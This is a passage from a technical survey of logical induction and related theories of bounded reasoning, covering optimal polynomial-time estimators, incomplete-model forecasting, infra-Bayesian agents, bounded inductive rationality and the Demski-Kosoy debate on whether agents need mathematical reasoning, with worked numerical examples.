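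Finally, a logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices. In the long run, a sentence's price today agrees with its expected price later, because a trader could profit from any predictable difference. Garrabrant and colleagues also show, roughly, that the market's probability for φ, conditional on φ's price later being above 95 percent, is at least about 95 percent. Self-referential sentences are an exception. Take a sentence that amounts to "my price on day n will be below 80 cents". A trader could profit from any clear gap between its price on day n and 80 cents, so as n grows, that price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it will fall on. But if the price is exactly 80 cents, the sentence is false, so conditional on that price the market rightly gives it a probability near zero. None of this guarantees that future prices will be accurate by any particular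 date. The market also learns to expect no contradiction in proofs from the axioms up to any given length, but it never becomes certain that there is none at all.

### Where the logic enters

The stream of theorems is one of two parts of the construction that contain logic. The market has no rules for "for every" or "there is", and treats a sentence that begins with "there is" as a single unit. It learns about such sentences only from the published theorems, so those theorems must include the axioms for both phrases. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as receiving messages such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true". If the stream came from a prover for set theory instead of arithmetic, the algorithm would learn set theory.

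The other part is the valuation of holdings, which uses classical truth tables and so assumes the excluded middle. Every labelling makes either φ or not-φ true, so a pair with one share of each is worth exactly $1 from the first day. If each share costs 40 cents, a trader can buy the pair for 80 cents and count a sure profit of 20 cents, even if no proof will ever settle φ. If bets paid only on proof, the pair might never pay anything, and the trader would have no sure profit. Classical truth tables also treat φ and "not not-φ" as equivalent, so a trader can profit from any difference in their prices.

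The traders, the budgets and the search for stable prices use no logic. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the basic sentences could instead describe the pixels of a webcam image, or some could describe pixels and others numbers, and related criteria use no sentences. Logical induction takes an intermediate position on whether to build in deduction. The designer supplies theorems as data and truth tables for scoring the traders, but no rules for reasoning ahead of the proofs, which the market has to learn from traders that happen to succeed.

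### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, which they call underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The individual steps clearly take an enormous amount of computation. If 100 sentences are in play, checking one list of prices against every labelling can take 2^100 evaluations, and a coarse grid with eleven possible prices per sentence contains 11^100 lists. The algorithm also has to run n traders on day n, each with its own time limit.

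Some of this computation is needed for the guarantee, because the market has to hold up against every polynomial-time trading strategy. A market that only has to hold up against faster, simpler traders can use less computation, but its prices will reflect fewer patterns.

The length of a day also affects what it means to be ahead of the proofs. The theorem about provable patterns measures this lead in days, and later days' prices take longer to compute. Finding a moderately long proof would be quicker than computing the theorem's price, so the market saves time only on theorems whose proofs take longer to find than their prices take to compute.

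Nor can anyone work out in advance how long the market needs. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence and each margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence were a theorem. That program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem:

1. Search for a proof of the sentence.
2. At the same time, look for a day past the computed deadline on which the price is still too low.
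3. If the sentence is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so for a small enough margin the price is too low on some day after the deadline.

No program can decide this for arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that the guarantees have no deadlines and hold only in the limit, so an agent that consults a logical inductor on a given day has no assurance about any particular price. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that the algorithm is impractical and compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Nobody can run Solomonoff's method either, but practical systems that combine many weighted predictors follow the same pattern and often work well. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest testing whether a small market with simple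 traders, a narrow subject and approximate methods for finding prices would also work. This is a good defence of logical induction as a theory, but it gives a user no reason to rely on today's prices.

The market could exclude the sentences that cause the trouble by trading a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that some calculation will settle it. For these sentences, a long enough search always ends in a proof or a refutation, so the argument against computable deadlines would no longer apply. This would remove an obstacle to useful guarantees, but the guarantees themselves would still have to be proved.

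A similar recent proposal drops the limit. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures the incoherence of a language model's probabilities by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee with a portfolio of limited size. In the example above, with A at 0.7, B at 0.5 and a portfolio of one share in total, the best trade is to sell half a share of A and buy half a share of B, which guarantees 10 cents. The measure also counts profits from inconsistent answers to the same question in different wordings. It applies to a finite set of statements whose logical relations are already known, so it does not address how to learn those relations before they are proved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to that problem.

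Another objection is that all of the market's evidence comes from one formal system. Mathematicians also rely on numerical experiments, analogies and rough probabilistic arguments, and they sometimes believe a statement because a stronger system proves it. Part of the reply is that traders can use any of these methods that run in polynomial time. For instance, a trader can run a randomised test for prime numbers, with a fixed rule in place of the random choices, and bet on the result. If the trader keeps winning, market prices will come to follow its bets. The designer can also add new axioms, because conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence consistent with the theory produces a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. But only the published theorems and the truth tables determine which traders win, so trading results can't reveal whether a heuristic is reliable about questions that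 the system can't settle.

A related complaint is that the criterion constrains the prices of undecidable sentences very little. Their limiting prices must lie strictly between 0 and 1 and be coherent with the other prices. They must also stay a minimum distance from 0 and 1, which is larger for sentences that a short program can produce but depends on an unknown constant. For a given undecidable sentence, the criterion gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.7. Someone who thinks there is good evidence that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and that a rational person should be nearly certain of it, will find the criterion too weak.

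The proof that these prices stay above zero shows why, under the criterion, such evidence can't simply drive them to certainty. If the price of an undecidable sentence sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since no theorem ever rules out the sentence, some labelling always counts it as true, and under that labelling the trader's worth grows without limit. Keeping prices above zero also lets the designer add axioms later, since nobody can usefully condition on a sentence with probability zero.

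How much the weakness matters depends on what the probabilities are for. An eavesdropper unsure what an encrypted message says could find out with a long enough calculation, and so could a programmer unsure which of two algorithms will finish first. If all practical uncertainty about mathematics is of this kind, an agent loses little by having arbitrary beliefs about undecidable sentences. But logical induction is incomplete as an account of what mathematicians should believe about the consistency of their axioms.

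Logical induction is also incomplete as an account of how mathematicians think. A mathematician can decide to work on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and look for related facts, but the algorithm has no way to direct its effort like this. A mathematician can also say what would have followed if Fermat's last theorem had been false. A logical inductor's probability for that case goes to zero, and nothing guarantees that its answers about the case will be sensible. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that how the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent. When a new theorem changes a price, the combined orders of all the traders explain the change, but that explanation may not resemble a reason a mathematician would give.

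## Learning criteria that mention no sentences or proofs

Apart from its stream of theorems and its truth tables, a logical inductor is a competition between programs. Three other theories also define an agent's success by comparing it with rival programs or hypotheses, but they use no formal language. Instead of sentences, they use a large class of similar questions, a sequence of observations, or a sequence of choices that earn rewards.

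### The best guess a fast program can make

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet on a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend claims that the number is not prime, offering to pay ten times your stake if it is. You can't test this in your head, but about 6 percent of numbers of that size are prime, and this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Ruling out those factors multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24 percent (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22). The bet is worth taking if the chance is above about 9 percent, as it is here. You would lose this one, though, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099.

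Kosoy doubts that every mathematical sentence has a meaningful probability of this kind. A direct test settles the licence plate question in a predictable time, but when Kosoy wrote, nobody could say how long it would take to settle whether any odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors. The theory therefore starts with a class of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution describing how often each question of that size comes up.

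An estimator is a program that takes a question x and returns a number P(x) in time polynomial in k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The estimator is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k)

Both averages are over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks faster than any power of 1/k. Giving honest probabilities minimises expected squared error. Suppose no fast program can tell the questions in some group apart, and 30 percent of them have the answer yes. Answering p to all of them gives an average squared error of 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is lowest at p = 0.3.

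In one example from cryptography, the best estimate is one half. A one-way function is quick to compute but too hard for any fast program to reverse. Cryptographers believe that such functions exist, but this is an assumption. Suppose a one-way function never gives two inputs the same output. We apply it to a random string of bits, pick some positions at random, and ask whether the original string has an odd number of 1s in those positions. The output determines the answer, but no fast program can guess the answer noticeably better than a coin toss. Kosoy proves that always answering ½ is therefore optimal. Its average squared error is ¼, and a program with a noticeably lower error could be turned into one that guesses the answer noticeably better than a coin toss.

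Optimal estimators keep several benefits of logical induction. They are calibrated, so among the questions to which they assign probabilities between 70 and 80 percent, roughly that share have the answer yes, provided that enough questions fall in the range. Their estimates for mutually exclusive properties add up as probabilities should. They also provide a limited way to reason about impossible cases, which logical induction lacks. If it is hard enough to tell that x lacks some property, the theory can still give a well-defined probability for what would follow if x had it.

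Proving that a particular estimator is optimal is usually hard, because it means proving that no fast program does better. Kosoy instead proves two general existence theorems. They use a weaker sense of "optimal", in which the excess error only has to vanish when averaged over time limits. In one theorem, the estimator gets a short hint for each size and time limit. An optimal estimator then exists for any class of questions, because the hint can be the best program of a given length. But finding the hint may take an enormous amount of computation, and for some classes no program can find it.

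The other theorem needs no hint if a fast program can generate random questions together with their answers. The cryptographic question qualifies, because one can pick the string first and then apply the function. With a time limit of K steps, the estimator works as follows:

1. List every program of up to about log₂ K bits.
2. Generate about (log₂ K)⁴ solved questions, and run every program on each of them for K steps.
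3. Choose the program with the lowest squared error, and run it on the question that needs an answer.

This takes polynomial time, since the list has at most about 2K programs, but it is impractical. When K is one million, the programs have at most 19 bits, which is too short for almost anything useful, and testing them all takes about 10^17 steps.

The digits of π are an awkward case for this theory. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the 2^k-th binary digit of π is a 1. The constant estimate ½ isn't optimal, even though it looks like the right answer. At every size, either the program that always answers 0 or the program that always answers 1 makes no error. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both programs at every size, so it would have to get almost every digit right. Kosoy uses this argument to rule out optimal estimators without hints for any hard class in which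 the answer depends only on k. Asking about a random position among the first 2^k digits avoids this problem, but there is no obvious quick way to generate such digits for practice, so the theorem about solved questions doesn't apply.

The theory's estimators also do not improve as theorems arrive, and their guarantee holds on average over a class of questions, not for any particular one. The formal theory does not even cover the licence plate example, because primality has a polynomial-time test and an optimal estimator for large numbers would just compute the answers. Kosoy suggests restricting the estimators to a weaker class of programs but does not work this out.

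### Forecasting with incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) returns to learning over time and to markets. A forecaster sees a sequence one bit at a time, and at each step it assigns probabilities to all the ways the sequence might continue. If every even-numbered bit is 0 but the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated to model, a good forecaster should still learn the pattern in the even-numbered bits.

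A Bayesian learner can fail to do this, because each of its hypotheses has to assign probabilities to all the bits. For example, suppose that 80 percent of the odd bits are 1s, and the learner has two hypotheses:

- Hypothesis A gives every even bit probability 1 of being 0, and treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses.
- Hypothesis B gives every even bit probability 0.9 of being 0, and every odd bit probability 0.8 of being 1.

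After 100 bits of each kind, Bayes' rule has moved the odds towards B by a factor of about 6,000. B's better forecasts of the odd bits outweigh its worse forecasts of the even ones, so the learner keeps expecting a tenth of the even bits to be 1s, although they are all 0s. A third hypothesis could combine the strengths of A and B, but if the odd bits are complicated enough, the designer can't be sure of having a hypothesis that gets both kinds right.

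An incomplete model can leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The model "every even-numbered bit is 0, the others are anything" is the set of all distributions that assign probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0.

The forecaster learns such models much as a logical inductor learns from traders. Gamblers bet against it at its own odds, and it chooses forecasts that limit what any of them can win. For each incomplete model, Kosoy adds gamblers whose bets are profitable whenever the model is true and the forecasts depart from it. For the even-bit model, a gambler can bet before each even position that the next bit will be 0. If the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.9, the gambler pays 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1. The gambler never loses while the pattern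 holds. If its total winnings can't exceed $5, the forecaster can give a probability of 0.9 or less at most 50 times. The same reasoning applies to any probability below 1, so the forecasts for even positions must approach certainty. The gambler never bets on odd positions, so it doesn't need to predict them.

Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge with probability 1 to every true model on the list. Several models can be true at once, each describing a different feature of the sequence. The result holds even if an opponent chooses the unmodelled bits after seeing the forecasts. The models can also be statistical. If an instrument has three possible readings, a model might require only that each has a probability of at least 10 percent. Such a model is true of any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random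 reading 30 percent of the time.

Like a logical inductor, the forecaster can use partial knowledge. Its forecasts are also proper probability distributions at every step, while a logical inductor's prices become coherent only in the limit. But the only logical relations the forecaster has to respect are those that appear as patterns in the bits. The theorem also gives no guarantee for sequences that only look random. If the odd bits are remote digits of π, the model "every odd bit is a fair coin toss" is strictly false, because the digits of π are fixed. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the forecasts approach 50 percent, as a logical inductor's prices would if no fast program could predict the digits.

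Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that the forecasts exist, but does not analyse how long they would take to compute, which remains unknown. There is also no deadline by which the forecaster must have learned a pattern.

### Acting on the worst case

An agent that acts on an incomplete model needs a rule for whatever the model leaves open. Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing such a theory in 2020, under the name infra-Bayesianism. The agent's beliefs are sets of distributions, and it values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable distribution in the set:

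value of a policy = the minimum, over all distributions μ in the set, of the policy's expected reward under μ

The agent then picks the policy with the highest value. In the example above, a ticket that pays $1 if the next even bit is 0 is worth $1. A ticket that pays $1 if the next odd bit is 0 is worth nothing, because some distribution in the set makes that bit certain to be 1. A ticket on 1 is worth nothing for the same reason, so the agent would prefer a sure 30 cents to either. Tossing a coin to choose between the two tickets is better still, because it yields 50 cents on average whatever the bit is, provided the environment can't predict the toss.

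*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind, built for simple repeated choices. The agent averages as a Bayesian would where the designer has grounds for assigning probabilities, and takes the minimum only over possibilities that have no probabilities.

Updating on evidence takes care, because an agent that always looks at the worst case can abandon its own plans. Suppose it considers two distributions, X and Y, and a fair coin toss comes first. On tails, the agent receives 0 under X and 1 under Y. On heads, it chooses between two bets, A and B.

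| | Expected reward under X | Expected reward under Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A, once the coin shows heads | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet B, once the coin shows heads | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plan to take A, before the toss | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Plan to take B, before the toss | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Before the toss, A is the better plan. But an agent that saw heads and ignored tails would switch to B. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by adding a constant to each distribution's score, equal to the expected reward from the outcomes the observation ruled out. Y keeps its 0.5 from tails, so X is still the worst case and the agent sticks with A. If the set contains only one distribution, the constant doesn't affect the choice, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

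The experiments by Aryal and colleagues show the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. In one, an agent repeatedly chose between two arms. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 arm could also lose the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no estimate of the probability that it was in a risky world.

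When 99 percent of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that started out 99 percent sure of being safe had a median regret of about 610. It suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99 percent of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times, which gave it a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

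How much such an agent can learn depends on its sets. In another experiment, one arm paid with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An adversary could reset both probabilities every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed it at least 0.4 on average, and no run of good results from the first arm would have changed its choice. Ignoring those results is sensible against an adversary, but without one, the agent could miss the chance to learn that the first arm is better.

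To learn more, an agent needs many candidate models and a way to find out which are true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies how fast an agent can learn this. Each model gives a convex set of distributions over outcomes for every action, and the environment may choose any distribution in the set each round. For example, a household robot might have precise probabilities for its own movements but only a wide set of distributions for what the people around it will do. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best reward that a true model guarantees.

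The forecasting algorithm is another prediction market, partly inspired by logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the forecasts stray from it. There is also a pessimist, which profits if the forecasts are too optimistic about reward. The pessimist is necessary because a forecast can agree with a true model and still overestimate the reward. Suppose a model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for an action whose actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model, so the model's bettor would never correct it. The algorithm sets odds that hold the bettors' total wealth constant, so none of them can keep profiting forever.

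Unlike a logical inductor, this market has an explicit limit on its total error. Appel and Kosoy measure each round's forecast error from 0 to 1. With 1,000 models, the errors relative to any true model add up to at most about 12, with 99 percent probability, however many rounds there are. With a million models, the limit rises only to about 19. For tasks that take several steps, the agent's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, while the best earlier bound grew with the two-thirds power of that number.

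These bounds count rounds, not computing time. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm for multi-step tasks is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time one could match its square-root growth. The guarantees also apply only to models that are true, so the difficulty with the digits of π remains. If the agent's only true model allows the digits to be anything, its worst-case rule treats a bet on a digit as worthless, however evenly the digits have fallen so far. (Agents that can query a computer, which the next section discusses, have another way to deal with such digits.)

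### Hypotheses that bid for control

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, handle the digits directly by judging hypotheses on the rewards they bring. In each round, the agent faces some options, picks one, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also states an estimate of that reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. An agent is a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

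- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

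An auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis has an account, which starts at zero, and each round runs as follows:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or the balance of its account if that is lower.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance. For example, the ith hypothesis on the list might receive 1/(n × i²) in round n.

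A hypothesis whose estimates are too high loses money and can then no longer win. Its allowances add up to infinity over time, so it eventually gets another chance. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, so the allowances cannot fund overestimation for long.

Suppose that in each round t, the agent chooses between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 2^t-th digit of π is even. (Oesterheld and colleagues use an equivalent bet that pays out the binary digit itself.) Computing the digits soon becomes infeasible, and suppose the agent cannot predict their parity any better than a coin toss.

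One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises a reward of 0.6. The reward always matches the promise, so the hypothesis never accumulates losses, and the coverage condition allows the agent to reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.6. The digit yields only 0.5 on average, so the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

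A rival hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.7. It can outbid the sure option only when it has more than 0.6 in its account. If it wins with barely more than that and the digit is odd, it is left with almost nothing. If it is third on the list, its allowance in round n is 1/(9n), so it can't win again until the round number is about 220 times higher. The agent never stops testing the rival, but the tests become extremely rare.

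If the sure option gave a reward of 0.4, the agent would instead learn to choose the digit. A hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 earns slightly more than that on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true of every other promise below 0.5, so the agent learns to value the bet at one half without having any probabilities for sentences about π. It isn't guaranteed to choose well in the first round, or by any particular date.

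More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option that guarantees some reward, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that high. This protects the agent from Dutch books in the limit. A hypothesis that gives advice on only some decisions can still be useful, because it can promise 0 on the others.

The theory also handles decisions that depend on a prediction of the agent. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to choose, and so would know that the other was better, which is a contradiction. A bounded agent learns that it earns nothing whenever it takes the second option, and settles on the first. The theory does not have to define what reward the untaken option would have given.

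In principle, these agents need little more computation than their hypotheses. If each hypothesis may use g(t) steps in round t, up to a constant factor, the agent needs g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. It starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds more, and it doesn't have to search for stable prices. The agent does need more than g(t) steps, because otherwise some hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

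The agent needs less computation than a logical inductor because it learns less. It aims only at the current round's reward, and a theorem affects its choices only if some hypothesis uses it to win auctions. It also sees its reward at the end of each round, even if the reward depends on a digit that no one could compute in time, whereas a logical inductor can wait for its results and learn patterns before the proofs arrive. The agent's estimates also don't have to fit together as probabilities do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could give the estimates the coherence that a logical inductor's prices reach in the limit.

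## Whether an agent must reason about mathematics to act well

The auction agent in the previous section has no beliefs about arithmetic, yet it learns what a bet on a digit of π is worth by seeing which options yield reward. If reward can teach an agent that much, reasoning about mathematics may be a waste of time. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy debated this in 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers.

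### Learning before seeing

Kosoy initially argued that an agent can judge its hypotheses by how well they predict what it observes. On this view, a hypothesis doesn't need to contain statements with a logic of their own. Demski replied that the same reasoning, taken further, would make prediction unnecessary too, because predictions matter only insofar as they help to earn reward. An agent could instead try many strategies and keep those that earn the most, an approach called model-free reinforcement learning. A strategy that needed a model of the world could build one internally. It is therefore hard to prove that requiring predictions does more than give an agent a better set of initial strategies.

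Even so, Demski expects any sufficiently intelligent agent to learn from prediction, because prediction brings much more feedback. A household robot might receive one rating a day from its owner. If it also sees ten camera images a second, it has 864,000 chances a day to discover that its model of the house is wrong. Skill at predicting images helps the robot tidy up, and it can acquire that skill just by watching.

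Demski then proposes reasoning as another task of this kind. An agent can set itself puzzles and check its answers, which takes computing time but no observations. Prediction lets an agent learn about a situation before it has to act, and reasoning could let it learn before it has seen the situation.

Demski gives the example of an agent that has never played chess but soon plays well after someone explains the rules. It can't have learned this from real games, so it has probably practised on imaginary ones. Once an agent knows the rules, its play should be limited by thinking time, not by the number of games it has played. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, but its designers set up those practice games. Demski wants a theory in which the agent thinks of practising by itself. A criterion that Demski credits to Jack Gallagher makes this more precise.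 A theorist may judge an agent on a long sequence of problems, but the agent must not be told the sequence when it faces one of them. It has to work out for itself which imaginary cases resemble the real one.

### Practice runs or proofs

Kosoy objected to the way Demski framed the question. She argued that people can only speculate about what happens inside an intelligent agent, but they should be able to say what such an agent achieves. She usually expresses this as a regret bound, which limits how much less reward the agent earns than some benchmark. The bound concerns only reward, but her algorithms for achieving it still depend on prediction. They use posterior sampling, in which the agent keeps probabilities for several models of its environment, draws one model at random according to those probabilities, and acts for a while as if that model were true. It then updates the probabilities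 by Bayes' rule, which favours the models that predicted best.

Kosoy knew of no natural model that linked logic to reward in the same way, though she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong. She didn't dismiss the idea of an agent that makes up maths puzzles, but she wanted someone to specify what advantage the puzzles would give the agent.

The chess example doesn't meet that demand. It makes the benefit of practice plausible but doesn't show how much reward an agent gains or under what conditions. It also involves very little logic. A practice game ends after finitely many moves, and the agent finds out who won by applying the rules, without needing axioms, proofs, or statements about all possible games.

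In Demski's argument, the agent would test ways of reasoning on programs it can run, keep the ones that work, and apply them to programs it can't run. This doesn't require formal proofs. Kosoy suggested that someone might want logic so that the agent could prove theorems about programs that take too long to run, but Demski answered that this wasn't the argument. Demski resisted limiting the practice to questions that a computation is sure to settle, since the limit might exclude something useful. But the agent can't check its reasoning against a program that never finishes, so the feedback the argument relies on has to come from computations that do.

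A proof can still rule out rare failures that practice runs might miss. If an agent compares two programs on 1,000 random inputs and finds no difference, it can be about 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than 0.3 percent of such inputs. That confidence is enough for many purposes, but not if one rare input would be disastrous or if an opponent chooses the inputs. A proof that the programs always agree covers every input. Whether it is worth looking for one depends on the stakes and how long the search takes.

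Demski and Kosoy disagreed partly about what a theory is for. Demski thought Kosoy had a fairly fixed notion of regret and was looking for algorithms that keep it low. Demski was looking for a notion of success that captures things people evidently do, such as judging that an unproved conjecture is probably true. By that standard, logical induction was a big step forward, whether or not it ever helps an agent earn more reward. Kosoy answered that she also tries to refine her criteria, and that logical induction had helped move her towards incomplete models, but she didn't think the logic was the important part. Her forecaster from the previous section supports this to some extent, since it keeps the market and the partial hypotheses but has no logical sentences. It also lacks the guarantee of learning theorems before they are proved, which is much of what made logical induction a theory of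 conjecture.

### An agent with a computer

In the same exchange, Kosoy sketched an alternative she called Turing reinforcement learning. The agent has a computer attached to it. Besides acting in the world, it can run any program on the computer for a limited time and read the output. The agent knows from the start that a program always gives the same output. Its hypotheses about the world can mention programs, as in "the tide in this harbour will match the output of this program". Such a hypothesis is an incomplete model, because it doesn't describe the world outside the harbour.

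Kosoy's agent decides for itself which programs are worth running and when, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the designer decides in advance which hypotheses the agent has enough computing power to consider.

She explained how this lets an agent reason before it observes, using the example of two programs that always give the same answer, one short and slow, the other long and fast. In a version with made-up numbers, an agent sees the readings from a machine each morning and has one minute to choose between two settings. The right setting earns $1 and the wrong one earns nothing. A program 100 bits long works out the right setting from the readings, but takes ten minutes. A program 10,000 bits long gives the same answer in one second.

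The short program takes far less data to learn. There are 2^100 programs of that length. If each wrong one has an even chance of matching any day's result, each day rules out about half of the remaining programs, so the agent can identify the right one after about 100 days. By the same reasoning, the long program takes about 10,000 days. An agent that learned only from the machine would soon know a correct program that was too slow to use, and would then wait decades for one that was fast enough.

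With a computer, the agent can run the slow program day and night on made-up readings and look for a fast program that gives the same answers. It still needs about 10,000 examples, but each takes ten minutes instead of a day.

| What the agent learns | Source of the data | Examples needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow program describes the machine | The machine | About 100 | 100 days |
| The fast program matches the slow one | The computer | About 10,000 | About 70 days |
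| The fast program describes the machine (learned directly) | The machine | About 10,000 | About 27 years |

After about 170 days, the agent knows enough to use the fast program. If it guesses until then, it loses about $85. An agent without a computer would guess for 27 years and lose about $5,000. A logically omniscient agent, which would already know every program's output, would do only slightly better in this case than the agent with a computer. It could choose correctly from day 100, after losing about $50.

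Kosoy later argued that a good regret bound should lie between those two extremes. Matching an agent that knows every output is usually infeasible, but a standard that ignores programs doesn't measure how well the agent uses its computer. She had outlined a possible bound of this kind in 2019. If a claim about the world and a purely mathematical claim together guarantee some reward, the agent should learn to earn that reward once it has enough real experience to learn the first claim and enough practice computations to learn the second. She offered this as a goal and did not prove it.

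The two-program story provides the kind of link between reasoning and reward that Kosoy had found missing, although it links reward to computations rather than to formal logic. Demski agreed that it would capture part of the original idea.

The example covers how much data the agent needs but not how much computation the search takes. No computer could go through 2^100 programs, let alone 2^10,000, so a practical agent needs a class of programs with more structure. Kosoy's overview of her research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), suggests starting with automata, which are machines with a limited number of internal states. Known algorithms can identify an unknown automaton if they can run it on inputs of their choice and someone corrects each wrong guess with an input on which the guess fails. The number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states.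 An agent with a computer has no one to correct it, but it can keep using its current guess until that guess gives a wrong answer, which then serves as the correction. Automata are much weaker than programs in general, so this is only a first step.

Such an agent can still use proofs, since a theorem prover is a program. A proof that the fast program always matches the slow one could save the agent 70 days of test runs. But the agent would have to learn to trust the prover, perhaps by checking that programs behave as its theorems imply. Kosoy would let the designer build in some facts about how programs work, but she doubts that a feasible algorithm could include anything as strong as proving theorems in Peano arithmetic. A weaker built-in rule might be that a program of the form "if A, output 0" outputs 0 whenever A is true. Once the agent has checked that 2 + 2 = 4, this rule gives it the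 output of every program that begins "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0", however the program continues.

The computer also lets an infra-Bayesian agent value a bet on a remote digit of π, which its worst-case rule would otherwise treat as worthless. The agent can check the digits within reach, and would find that 499,748 of the first million decimals are even. It could then hypothesize that the parity of the digits behaves like a fair coin, and value a $1 bet on a remote digit at about 50 cents. The hypothesis is strictly false, but Kosoy proposes to count it as true if no test with limited computing power can distinguish the digits from coin tosses. She expects that an existing definition of randomness can be adapted for this. MIRI's researchers needed a similar definition in 2016 to apply their EvOp algorithm to mathematics.

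### When experience is too dangerous

By 2023, Kosoy had renamed her proposal "metacognitive agents", because reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. In the real world, some mistakes are permanent. If an agent knows that one of two bridges will collapse under its weight, it can't safely find out which by driving across them. But if it has the plans of both bridges, it can calculate the loads, and an error in a practice calculation only wastes time.

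*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes this point in general terms. Running a program rarely does irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error, even when it can't safely learn about the world that way. It can then use those facts to work out what its beliefs about the world imply for its plans. This is a better argument for mathematical reasoning than the chess example, because a chess player could eventually learn from real games instead, but an agent can't learn from experience when its first mistake would be fatal.

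*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also explains why logical induction would not be enough for such an agent. A metacognitive agent has to achieve goals, but logical induction is designed to produce accurate beliefs. A logical inductor waits for theorems to arrive in a fixed order, which Kosoy calls "astronomically inefficient", instead of choosing which programs to run as a metacognitive agent would. It also doesn't use what it has learned to improve how it learns. These criticisms are fair, but they compare logical induction, which has an algorithm and proofs, with a proposal that is still a list of research directions in the corresponding part of Kosoy's overview.

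### Beliefs about physics and programs together

An agent that learns from a computer needs beliefs that connect the numbers on the screen with the mathematics behind them. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel represent both in a single hypothesis, which is roughly a convex set of probability distributions over pairs. Each pair consists of a possible state of the physical world and a possible "computational universe", which is a table that assigns an output to every program. Only one table is correct, but the agent doesn't know which.

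Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a screen shows 0 or 1, which makes four possible pairs. The belief "the screen shows the program's output" rules out the two pairs in which they differ, but doesn't determine how likely the other two are. If an agent with this belief sees a 1 on the screen, it learns by looking that the program outputs 1, which is a mathematical fact. If it works out the output in some other way, it can predict what the screen will show.

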